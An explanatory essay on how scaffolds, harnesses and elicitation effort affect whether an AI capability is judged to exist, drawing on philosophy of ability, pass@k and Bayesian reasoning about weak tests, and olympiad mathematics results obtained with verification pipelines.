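# Agent scaffolding and elicitation effort in deciding whether an AI capability exists

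## Models, scaffolds and alarm criteria

An alarm criterion is a statement, made in advance, of an observation about artificial intelligence (AI) that its author would treat as grounds for alarm or action. Someone who announces "I'll worry when a computer can do X" has stated one informally; AI companies publish longer versions in their safety policies. Nearly all of these statements have "an AI" or "a model" as the grammatical subject, and both terms are vaguer than they look. In practice, people use and test a trained network with software around it, which supplies part of the network's input, stores notes, runs programs on request and restarts the network when it stops. Engineers call this software a scaffold or a harness. The same network can fail a task inside one scaffold and pass it inside another. The result also depends on how much effort the testers put into elicitation, the work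 of getting a good performance from the network. Whether an AI capability "exists" can therefore depend on what somebody counts as the AI and how much effort went into the test.

### Why people state a criterion in advance

The most developed alarm criteria are in if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes a commitment that if a model has capability X, its developer must have a matching set of safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or further development until those safeguards work. He calls capability X the tripwire. His example is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Such commitments are attractive partly for political reasons, because people who expect such a model soon and people who expect it never can accept the same commitment.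 The sceptics expect that it will require little more than running tests. A tripwire also gives test designers a target and lets a company use its own forecasts to set the date by which its safeguards must work. Painter, in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, describes company policies that follow this pattern and specify when a firm must increase security as AI advances.

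Another reason concerns how people judge feats after the event. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, recalls a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative replies: a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, a breakthrough raised the Winograd score to about 70%, which was closer to the predicted limit but still below it. Yudkowsky argues that people who can confidently rule things out for decades should readily be able to name things that won't happen within two years.

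He also argues that no sign short of the thing itself will ever settle the matter, and part of his reasoning applies directly to scaffolds. The first impressive-sounding feats that machines manage tend to be the ones that have a shortcut and whose difficulty people had most overrated. In his view, when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers mostly learned that chess can be won with techniques that don't generalise. Sceptics accused of "moving the goalposts" can therefore sometimes reply, reasonably, that the feat turned out to mean less than everyone had thought.

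A written criterion makes that answer harder to abuse, because readers can check the feat against it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists criteria that people might have written in 2020, such as AI behaviour that looks deceptive, and argues that AI has since met or nearly met them all. But a list drawn up afterwards can't show what anyone would have agreed to beforehand. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a better example. It brings together writers from two camps, one expecting AI to transform the world within a decade and the other expecting gradual change like that brought by electricity. They agree in print that if developers build and deploy "strong AGI" in the next decade, meaning AI that learns, adapts and coordinates at least as well as top humans, then the gradualist view has failed or is no longer useful.

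Stating a criterion in advance pins down the feat. It does much less to pin down the performer.

### From the weights outward

A model, in the strict sense, is the trained network, identified by its weights (the numbers that training sets) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them). In a language model this network does one narrow thing. It takes a list of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and returns a score for every token that could come next. Everything else comes from the layers around it:

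1. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and a sampling rule picks each new token from the scores, either by taking the highest or by a weighted random draw.
2. The prompt is the text that goes in first: the task, any instructions, perhaps a few solved examples.
3. The reasoning budget limits how many tokens the network may produce while working on a problem before it has to answer.
4. Memory between steps is a store outside the network, from which software copies earlier notes and results back into the input.
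5. Tools are programs, such as a web search or a code interpreter, that run when the network's output requests them.
6. An act-and-check loop feeds the result of each action back in and calls the network again, until the work passes some check or the budget runs out.
7. Many attempts with selection means running the same task repeatedly and keeping one answer, by a vote, a test or another model's verdict.
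8. Several agents means that a number of such loops, each with its own instructions, divide the work and pass results to one another.
9. Human help runs from a hint halfway through to a person's choice of which result to hand in.

Practitioners explain the terms for an agent's parts differently, so Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published a glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). It describes the model alone as having no memory between calls and no loop, so that it answers one prompt and stops. It uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions and the management of its input) and "harness" for the part that calls the model and ends the run, but notes that products such as Anthropic's Claude Code use "harness" for everything except the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the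 two words as synonyms and notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

The broad usage of "scaffold" is the convenient one for alarm criteria. In this usage, a scaffold is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory, retries and control flow. A system is a model together with its scaffold and tools, treated as a single actor. A bare model is a model run through a minimal, general interface with no tools or task-specific help, which is roughly the first three layers with a plain prompt. Human help is not part of the system.

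*How good is your harness?* statistically separates the contributions of the harness and the language model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical tasks for agents, and finds that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model. Some harnesses also suit some models better than others, so no single ranking of scaffolds holds for every model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, relays another team's experiment on the separate components of a harness. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points, tools 3.3 and middleware (software that sits between the other parts) 2.2, while the system prompt alone subtracted 2.3. These are modest numbers from one experiment, but they show that adding more scaffold does not always improve results.

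Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, by prompting, scaffolding, repeated sampling or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Much of this work goes into choosing and repairing the scaffold. Under the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, developers experiment with several agent scaffolds, train the model to use tools, and read the transcripts for simple failures. METR's evaluation guidelines aim for a level of effort that a small, experienced team could hopefully manage within a month. Testers do this because, as Karnofsky notes, a model that seems to lack a capability might show it with a different prompt, different fine-tuning or more tools. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a result in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% under low elicitation and 62.2% under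 high elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults. This result covers only one model, now old, on one benchmark.

Fine-tuning fits awkwardly among elicitation methods because it changes the weights. By the strict definition, the model that passes the test after fine-tuning is a different model from the original.

### A month of research, done by "an AI"

Consider this criterion: "I will be alarmed when an AI completes, without human help, a research project that takes an expert a month."

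The sentence is invented, but similar criteria have been proposed. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, lists the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and development as a candidate tripwire. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) starts from a red line that scientists suggested in 2024: AI systems should not be capable of improving themselves, or one another, unless people explicitly approve the work and assist in it. It adds that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. OpenAI's threshold mentions "a superhuman research-scientist agent", a phrase that *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes as unmeasurable. METR also uses expert time as a measure, estimating the difficulty of every task in its suite by how long a person with the relevant expertise would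 need.

"An AI" in the sentence could include the layers up to any point. If it includes only the network and its reasoning budget, the network has to write out the whole project in one response, which is conceivable for a mathematical proof but not for anything that needs experiments. If it also includes the tools and the loop, the AI is something like a coding agent that can run experiments for days. If it includes several agents, "an AI" refers to a group that is more like a department than an individual.

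If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which evaluators call pass@k. A system that finishes the project in 5% of attempts has about a 92% chance of finishing it at least once in 50. The chance that all *k* attempts succeed is *p*^*k*. In Anthropic's example, a 75% success rate per trial gives about a 42% chance of three successes in a row. So the same system may "complete" the project rarely or almost always, depending on how attempts are counted. The 92% is useful only if something can identify a successful attempt, and if a person does this, the project has had human help.

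An early product shows how little the word "AI" specifies. Scott Alexander's essay *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, examines the "AI scientist" made by the company Sakana. People give it a computer program; it prompts itself for hypotheses about the program, tests them with a coding submodule, and uses a language model to write up the results as a paper. Experts who read the papers found them trivial and poorly reasoned. In a passage excerpted in Rad Geek People's Daily's *What I’m Reading*, Alexander expects that one of these papers will eventually barely meet a real journal's standards "and nobody will be convinced of anything". He then imagines an invention found by filtering a million machine-generated ideas.

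A scaffold can contain human help, even though the phrase "without human help" seems to exclude only the last layer. If the scaffold's author knew the project and wrote a plan for it into the prompts, much of the month's thinking may have been done before the month began. The author can also be another model. *AI4AI at Test-Time: Strong-to-Weak Capability Transfer via Harnesses* (2026) concerns scaffolds that transfer ability from stronger models to weaker ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the gradualists in the Asterisk essay, would draw the boundary even further out, because they hold that any notion of general AI is a joint property of the system and its environment.

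### Four possible results

Suppose testers give the month-long project to a bare model, and then to a system built around the same model.

| | The system fails | The system succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **The bare model fails** | No success to argue about; the criterion stays unmet on the evidence so far | Disputed: has "an AI" completed the project? |
| **The bare model succeeds** | The model can do it and the scaffold got in the way | The criterion is met on either reading |

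If the bare model succeeds, there is little to argue about, even if the scaffolded system fails, because the testers can remove the scaffold. If both fail, people may still disagree about whether the testers tried hard enough, but nobody has a finished project to point to. The difficult case is when the bare model fails and the system succeeds. One observer sees a month of expert work that no human did, while another sees a network that failed and some clever software. Such disputes already make headlines. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* discusses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on a benchmark in one harness and 99.9% in another.

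Someone who would rather not be alarmed can dismiss a test result in two ways. The first is to say "it cannot do it" after a weak test. A bare model, or a system with a hurried scaffold, fails the project, and the observer concludes that AI lacks the capability. If the testers have tried only the bare model, they know only that the case belongs somewhere in the top row of the table. An observer who says "it cannot do it" places the case on the left of that row without the evidence to do so.

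After a strong test, an observer may object that "the scaffold did it", accepting that the project got done but crediting the software and its builders rather than the model. Sometimes this is literally true. *AI4AI at Test-Time* classifies how scaffolds handled tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Fixed rules in the scaffold often solved the BigToM task outright, while on MuMA-ToM the model almost always did the work itself.

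One person can use both dismissals in turn without being dishonest. Suppose a bare model fails the project in March, and she says that AI cannot do research. In June, engineers give the same model memory, tools and a loop, the project gets done, and she says that the scaffold did it. Each remark may sound reasonable at the time, but together they mean that only success by a bare model could ever alarm her, even though her criterion required only that "an AI" succeed.

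## What it means for a model to have a capability

Saying that a model cannot do a task, or that the scaffold did it, is a claim about ability, a concept philosophers argued over long before language models existed. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply that work to machine learning. They hold that, roughly, a model has the capability to do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". To make this precise, they have to decide where the model ends, what counts as reliable, and what trying could mean for a network that may have no intentions.

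### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin use "model" strictly to mean the network's core function from tokens to scores, so the same weights on different chips are still the same model. Everything around that function, including the tokenizer, the prompt, content filters and outside programs, is a background condition of the test. Their running example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. An examiner has to decide how bright the room is, how long Kevin gets with each vase and whether he may feel the glaze, and these are likewise background conditions.

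They draw the line here because evaluators already use the same name for a model when they vary its prompts and sampling rules. They place even the tokenizer outside the line, although developers train each network with a particular one, because researchers have raised a model's score on an abstract reasoning test by splitting the text into different tokens.

The examiner also has to define success. This is easy for two-digit addition, where each problem is a pair of numbers and the right answer is their sum, but much harder for a month of research. Harding and Sharadin suspect that scientific discovery may never suit a ready-made benchmark, because most people can't do it and nobody understands it well.

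### Luck, bad light and memorised answers

The simplest test of whether a model has an ability is to ask it one question under one set of conditions and see whether it answers correctly. This test fails when the model gets the right answer by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. It will eventually produce any given answer, even though hardly any claim about what it can do is true. An account of capability therefore has to require reliability, meaning success across a range of problems. How much reliability is enough depends on the capability. If the worry is hate speech, producing it in even one situation may be unacceptable.

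The simple test also goes wrong when a model fails at something it can do. Kevin still has the ability to recognise Ming vases when the light is too dim for him to use it. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance, as Noam Chomsky did for language in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) follows the usual definitions of competence as the internal knowledge that underlies a capacity, and performance as the observable behaviour of a system exercising it. The gap between them can be wide in language models. A few solved examples in the prompt, or an instruction to reason step by step, can raise scores on many tasks, and a "jailbreak" prompt can elicit answers that the model otherwise refuses to give. In Harding and Sharadin's view, the capability stays the same in these cases and the method of elicitation changes.

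One account that meets these two requirements is that a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does X. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis and think that most practitioners use it, usually without stating it.

They object that it is too permissive. Kevin might have memorised the labels of all the vases in the test, or he might be separating battered vases from clean ones in a collection where the battered ones happen to be the forgeries. Real models have done both. The language model BERT scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, its performance fell. GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard set of cause-and-effect questions.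 So the third requirement is non-coincidence, meaning that accidental success should not count as evidence of the ability.

In the simplest example, a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. In a variant, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 before posing the same sum, and the model happens to output 57. Both answers are correct, but the model didn't add the numbers either time. A tester could write a prompt like the first one for every sum, with the correct answer included, and the model would score 100%. On the orthodox analysis, this score would show that the model can add, and the same method would show that it can do any task whose answers the tester already knows.

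### Trying, for something that may have no will

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it is reliably true that if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at X, then the model succeeds at X. They call the first part of this conditional "trying," but say their account doesn't depend on the word.

They also offer a two-part behavioural test for it. The output must change when the tester changes something that matters to X, and it must stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. Suppose the question is "What is 23 + 34?" If the model is adding, then replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The "output 57" case fails the first part because the model would also answer 57 to 24 + 34. The random-number case fails the second because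 rewording the question may produce a different number. A model can also pass both parts and get the sum wrong, which means it tried to add and failed.

To evaluate a model in this way, testers generate many problems and run the model on them under several sets of conditions. They discard the outputs that fail a test for trying, which they must set in advance, and measure the success rate among the rest. If the model succeeds reliably under any one set of conditions, it has the capability. This procedure separates how often the model tries from how often it succeeds when it tries, which a raw score combines. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly lowers how often it tries, and its success rate when it does try stays about the same. Step-by-step prompting mostly raises the success rate when the model tries, with little effect on how often it tries.

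The account has gaps, most of which the paper acknowledges. Behavioural tests can't distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. In translation, almost any change to the input matters to the task, so there may be no irrelevant change to test with. Finding the best explanation of an output may require looking inside the network. The paper also leaves open what the test for trying should be when a language model is one module in a larger system, as it is in most of the disputed cases. When the task is research, for example, two good researchers with the same question would write different papers, so requiring the output to stay the same under rewording is too strict. A tester would have to check whether the findings stay the same.

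### The logic of "can" and "cannot"

Write R(M, X, B) for "under background conditions B, model M reliably succeeds at X when it tries". The two kinds of claim then look like this:

- M can do X: there is at least one B for which R(M, X, B) is true.
- M cannot do X: for every B, R(M, X, B) is false.

So anyone who claims a capability is claiming that suitable conditions exist, and anyone who claims an inability is claiming that none do. One set of conditions with reliable success, once testers have ruled out coincidence, is enough to prove the first claim. A failure under one set of conditions rules out only that set, and there are as many sets as there are prompts, tools and sampling rules to combine. Harding and Sharadin's own procedure can't escape this, because testers try several sets of conditions and then stop, while the definition covers all of them. (A pile of failures is still evidence,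 and how much it should weigh depends on how good the attempts were.)

In practice, people who say a model "cannot" do something mean that it fails across a limited range of prompts, such as those a competent engineer would find in a month. Stating that range makes the claim testable. Otherwise the claim covers every prompt anyone will ever write, when the evidence usually comes from a few dozen.

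*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) raises a further complication with the case of a falling plane. One of a hundred buttons on the console turns on the autopilot, and the others ignite the fuel. When the crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, Lizzie says "I can!" She is able to press any button but has no idea which is the right one, so the crew would be right to hold her answer against her. Yet a bystander who knows that the seventh button is the right one could truthfully say that Lizzie can turn on the autopilot, since she only has to press that button. Mandelkern and colleagues conclude that "can" has a subjective reading, which depends on what the agent knows, and an objective one, which depends on all the facts.

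Suppose a prompt would bring out a capability, but nobody has found that prompt. "The model can't do that" may then be true on the subjective reading, which depends on what the testers know how to do, and false on the objective reading, which depends on what the model would do with the right prompt. Which reading matters depends on the purpose. A firm choosing software for next week needs the subjective reading. A developer about to release a model to millions of people should worry about the objective one, since those people will be trying prompts for months and lose nothing by guessing wrong.

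### Abilities that circumstances hide

Philosophers also distinguish two kinds of ability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls specific and general. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve. The same player has only the general ability when miles from any court and without a racquet. Mandelkern and colleagues call the second kind generic and explain it as having the specific ability in a large enough share of normal situations. How large that share must be depends on the task. A basketball star can make a difficult three-point shot, in this sense, even if he misses half the time.

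Circumstances can block a specific ability without removing the generic one. A person who can generally break vases by dropping them can't break one that way while it is wrapped in thick bubble wrap. The usual term for this is masking. Harding and Sharadin apply it to a content filter that catches every harmful output. The model keeps its generic ability to produce such outputs but lacks the specific ability as deployed, and the system made up of model and filter lacks the ability altogether. This distinction matters for an alarm criterion because a filter is easy to remove, and a thief who copies the weights doesn't have to copy the filter.

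A model held back by a refusal or a clumsy prompt is like the tennis player without her racquet, because something stands between it and what it can do. The comparison is weaker for a model that lacks tools or control software, because these add something. The two sides disagree about whether a given scaffold is more like a racquet or more like a second player, and the tennis example can't settle that.

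Fine-tuning raises a similar question. Mandelkern and colleagues point out that "John can speak Greek" may mean that he speaks it or that he could learn it. Harding and Sharadin count the fine-tuned network as a new model, but if it needed very little extra training to do X, they take this as indirect evidence that the original could already do X.

A hopeless darts player might hit the bullseye once in his life by fluke. The philosopher Anthony Kenny denied that such a player has the ability to hit it. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, brings out the opposite intuition that once the dart is in the bullseye, it is very hard to deny that he was able to hit it *on that throw*. They can both be right if Kenny means the generic ability and the opposite intuition is about the specific one. Anyone who writes an alarm criterion has to choose between these senses, and often does so without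 noticing. The invented criterion about a month of research is met when an AI "completes" a project, which, read literally, requires only one success, even a fluke. If the wording were "can complete", a system that succeeds in 5% of attempts would probably not meet it.

### A boundary that moves with the tests

Harding and Sharadin admit that their line between a model and its scaffolding is largely a convention. Under their rule, which they call the fixed-point perspective, it makes sense to count scaffolding as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same across all evaluations of that model. They add that it seems right to treat especially complex scaffolding, such as software that chains many model calls together, as a change of architecture that creates a new model.

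Suppose again that a bare model fails the month-long project, but a system built around it reliably succeeds. Someone alarmed by this can argue that the testers varied the scaffold and kept the weights, so the scaffold is a background condition. The model therefore succeeds under some conditions, which means it has the capability. A sceptic can reply that this scaffold chains hundreds of calls and keeps its own files, so it is surely complex. That would make the system a new model, and the original still hasn't completed the project. Both arguments follow the rule, which gives no measure of complexity that would decide between them.

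The other half of the rule is no firmer, because what stays the same depends on who has been testing. Outsiders who can use a commercial model only through the company's web page always use it with the same hidden instructions, so under the rule they should count those instructions as part of the model. The company's engineers, who can switch the instructions off, should count them as a background condition. A single new test with the scaffold removed could change what counts as part of the model, even if the software stayed the same.

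So the rule does let both sides claim the same success, but it helps the sceptic less than it first seems to. If the scaffolded system is a new model, then that new model can do a month of research, and it meets a criterion about "an AI". Calling the system a new model helps the sceptic only when the criterion names a particular set of weights, or weights alone. Even then, the sceptic can say only that nobody has shown that the original model has the capability, which doesn't show that the model lacks it.

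### The system as the thing that can

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that thinking doesn't all take place in the head, which would mean that the search for the right boundary starts from a mistake. If part of the world does something we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the skull, Clark and Chalmers count that part of the world as part of the thinking. A person and an outside object that act on each other form a "coupled system", which they regard as a cognitive system in its own right. As causal evidence, they write that removing the object lowers the system's competence, just as removing part of its brain would, and that changing the object may change behaviour completely even if the inner structure stays the same.

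Applied to AI, this view holds that the ability belongs to the model and its scaffold together. Neither could have done the project alone, but that doesn't count against the system, just as it doesn't count against a brain that none of its parts could do the work alone. In Gertler's summary of the argument, though, the calculator that may belong to a person's mental equipment is one that she keeps clipped to her at all times and consistently uses. By that standard, a coding agent that a company always ships with the same harness might qualify, but a harness that testers put together for one examination and then threw away probably wouldn't. This condition is something like the fixed-point rule, with constant use in place of constant testing.

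Critics answer that a system can depend on something that isn't part of what has the capability. The system would also do worse without electricity, but nobody thinks the power station is doing research. Some add that control ultimately stays with the organism, or that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people read them, while brain states have meaning of their own. The objection about meaning is hard to apply to AI, because people dispute whether even the network's own states have meaning of their own. The objection about control is easier to apply, since the model's output determines what happens next in some scaffolds and a fixed script does in others.

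Santorio suggests in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* that when we say somebody can do X, we presuppose, roughly, that some state of that person is causally sufficient for X. If a model's success at X depended on its scaffold, this presupposition is in doubt when we say that the model can do X, but it holds when we say that the system of model and scaffold can, even though the machinery is the same in both cases.

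### Multiplying twelve-digit numbers

Imagine a language model that gets the product of two twelve-digit numbers right whenever it can call a calculator, but almost never without one. Can it multiply twelve-digit numbers?

Whether a failure shows that a model lacks a capability depends first on what the model had to work with. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks when a difference in behaviour between people and machines reflects a deep difference in capacity and when it is only superficial. For example, very few people can multiply twelve-digit numbers in their heads, so anyone who says that people can do it means with a pencil. A model that has to answer at once is therefore at a disadvantage in the comparison. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit among AI's critics of comparing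 machines with an inflated picture of human competence. Building on Firestone's point, Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison tests each model under the conditions in which it does best, because identical conditions can handicap one model more than another.

Room to write out its reasoning is the nearest thing a language model has to pencil and paper. The schoolbook method takes 144 single-digit multiplications, before any addition. If the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, it gets all 144 right only about 24% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per multiplication, that rises to about 87%. So a model may perform each step almost perfectly and still fail most of the problems, which looks more like a shortfall of performance than of competence. If prompting the model to check each line makes it succeed reliably, then it could already multiply and didn't need the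 calculator.

Suppose that no such prompt works. The orthodox analysis still implies that the model can multiply, provided that the background conditions may include a calculator, because under some conditions the model reliably gives the right answer. Harding and Sharadin's analysis requires one more experiment. The testers keep the problem the same but rig the calculator to return a wrong product. This changes the model's input but not the question, so a model that was multiplying should give the same answer as before. If it reports the wrong product, the best explanation is that it repeats whatever the calculator returns. It therefore isn't trying to multiply, in their sense, and its correct answers are no evidence that it can.

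*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) defines a model's capability at a task relative to how testers treat the task's prerequisites. It gives separate scores for leaving them alone, supplying them correctly and corrupting them. In the experiment above, a model that only copies would score roughly 0%, 100% and 0%. A model that can do some arithmetic would score slightly higher when the prerequisites are corrupted. For instance, it might reject a product ending in 3 for a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 8, because the product must end in 6.

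However, Harding and Sharadin say that to test a claim about a particular deployment, testers should use only the changes that the model could encounter there. If the calculator never fails in that deployment, rigging it is not a fair change, and the model passes. So on their account, the model lacks the generic ability but has the ability as deployed. Under the fixed-point rule, the ability also counts as present if every test includes the calculator, but it then belongs to a larger "model" that contains the calculator.

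Mandelkern and colleagues point out that an elevator can carry three thousand pounds, although elevators don't try to do anything. They explain this ability by what a person can do with the elevator. A normal operator can load it, press "up" and so make it carry the weight. Similarly, a normal engineer can attach a calculator to a model and get a correct product. But the model has the ability to multiply only if the engineer can get *the model* to multiply, and the original question was whether the model or the calculator does the multiplying.

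On Clark and Chalmers's view, the model and calculator together form a system that multiplies, at least if the calculator is always there. This is compatible with answering no in the rigged calculator case, because that answer is about the model and this one is about the whole system. It is also compatible with saying that the model can *use* a calculator, which hardly anyone would dispute. The model recognises when it needs one, passes on twenty-four digits without error and puts the result in the right place.

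People would argue much less about whether a model with a calculator can multiply than about whether a model with a memory file and a retry loop can do a month of research. This is probably because the calculator multiplies just as well when a child or a ten-line script uses it, while a memory file and a retry loop have never done any research without a model.

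## How weak elicitation makes a capability look absent

People often infer from a failed test that a model lacks an ability, although the failure rules out only the conditions that somebody tried. The inference usually goes like this:

1. Testers gave the model a task, using elicitation E.
2. The model failed.
3. If the model had been capable of the task, E would have shown it.
4. So the model is incapable of the task.

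The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and anybody can check the first two against the testers' records. The dispute is therefore about the third, the detection premise, which is a claim about how good the test was. People who argue this way often leave it out.

*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) is a clear example. It tested language models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for full proofs of six problems worth 7 points each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points out of 42, OpenAI's o1-pro averaged 1.2, and only four models scored above 5%. The paper concludes that current models are "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning". That follows from the scores only if a model capable of such reasoning would have shown it when the testers simply asked for a proof.

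### How much a failure should change an opinion

The detection premise is seldom plainly true or plainly false. A test has some chance of catching a capability that exists. Call that chance *d*, and let *p* be the probability that someone gave to the capability before the test. Assume also that a model without the capability never passes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model has the capability even though it failed:

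*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

An observer who thinks a model is 50% likely to have a capability should lower her estimate only to 44% if the model fails a test that detects the capability 20% of the time when it is present. If the test detects it 90% of the time, she should lower her estimate to 9%. News headlines would report both results the same way, as a failure by the model.

A weak test also does little to resolve disagreements. If a test has a 20% chance of detecting a capability the model has (*d* = 20%) and the model fails, someone who was 90% confident that the capability exists should still be 88% confident, and someone who was 10% confident should be 8% confident.

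Repeating a weak test helps only if the repetitions can go wrong for different reasons. Ten independent tests with *d* at 20% would lower the first observer's estimate from 50% to about 10%, nearly as low as one strong test would. But if all ten cut off the model's answer at the same length, they amount to little more than one test, and her estimate should stay near 44%.

Many benchmark results come from tests with a low *d*. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems come out. In *MathArena* (2025), Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues explain that they run each model with its provider's recommended settings, without further tuning, to avoid overfitting. This is sensible for comparing models, but it makes a low score weaker evidence of inability than it looks, because nobody was trying to find out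 how well the model could do. In the podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (AXRP, 2024), Barnes, of METR, contrasts the usual benchmark, which is just a data set, with a protocol in which testers first fix the model's spurious failures on practice tasks. She wants testers to ask how much evidence each result provides.

### One success in a hundred

The number of attempts strongly affects *d*. By the pass@k formula, a model that solves a problem in 1% of independent attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 300. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 90% chance of seeing only failures. Those ten failures would let him rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%. He would need about 300 failures in a row to lower that limit to 1%.

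If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 300 attempts will produce about three right answers and 297 wrong ones, which are useless to anyone who can't tell them apart. When the task is to write a program, automatic tests can often pick out the one that works. A written proof has to be read. If the reader is another model that approves every correct proof and 5% of the incorrect ones, it will approve about three correct proofs and fifteen incorrect ones, so only about one in six approved proofs will be correct. If it approves only one in a thousand incorrect proofs, that share rises to about 90%. So when successes are rare, a model may appear to lack a capability because the checker can't reliably identify its correct answers.

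Balunović and colleagues tested six models on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students. Each model wrote 32 proofs for every problem, judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and submitted the winner. One human judge read some of the raw proofs, found many of them very weak, and estimated that scores would probably have fallen below 10% without this selection. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 points out of 42, or about 32%, and GPT-5 scored 16, both below the 19 needed for a bronze medal.

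### The same model with a checking loop

MathArena's test already used more elicitation than most benchmarks do, and its results suggested that the best public models would not have won a medal. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, gave the same problems to Gemini 2.5 Pro in a different scaffold. They reported complete solutions to five of the six, about 86% of the marks, which would have won a human contestant gold.

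Their scaffold has no tools. They switched off web search and code, so it consists only of prompts and a loop:

1. The model writes a solution under a prompt that demands rigour and tells it to present a partial result if it has no complete one.
2. The model reviews and improves its own draft.
3. Under a second prompt, the model acts as a grader. It goes through the solution step by step and writes a bug report, which separates critical errors from gaps in the justification.
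4. Optionally, the model reviews the bug report and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model revises the solution in light of the report, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution after it has passed the grader five times, and gives up if serious errors keep coming back.

Huang and Yang also suggest why the earlier attempts failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens in a single query, and even a trivial fact may take a few thousand. In step 1 it almost always used them all, which they say isn't enough for a typical IMO problem. Step 2 gives it another 32,768. If they are right, part of what looked like a lack of mathematical ability was a limit on the length of a single response, which anyone could get round by calling the model again.

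This result calls for some caution. In the first experiments, the prompt for Problem 1 contained a hint to use induction, and the prompt for Problem 2 a hint to use analytic geometry. Huang and Yang later removed the hints, changed nothing else, and still got solutions, though this took more computation. They also ran the pipeline "some number of times" to get a correct solution, whereas MathArena fixed its number of samples beforehand, so the two scores don't reflect equal effort. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the result was neither preregistered nor independently verified, but adds that it fits with the other evidence. Unequal effort would invalidate a comparison between two models, but it matters much less here because a handful of complete proofs is enough to show that the model can produce them.

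The pipeline also solved five problems with either xAI's Grok 4 or GPT-5. The size of the improvement for Grok 4 is uncertain because Huang and Yang cite a MathArena score of 21.4% for it, while Balunović and colleagues list 5 points out of 42 (about 12%).

Results from a second competition remove most of the worries about self-reporting. MathArena ran the pipeline's public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC), which took place after Huang and Yang had released the code. Huang and Yang report that the model scored 57.7% alone, which would have placed it 92nd among the 434 human participants, and 94.5% with the pipeline, which would have placed it third. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later account of the project, MathArena's own experts marked the papers using grading schemes they had drawn up beforehand.

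The gains were much smaller in a third test. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), experts marked Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to sixty proof problems, produced with and without the pipeline.

| Problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 31.6% (best of 32 proofs) | about 86% (self-reported) |
| IMC 2025 | 57.7% | 94.5% |
| Luong and colleagues' basic set | 55.2% | 69.5% |
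| Their advanced set | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| – from USAMO 2025 | 33.3% | 52.4% |
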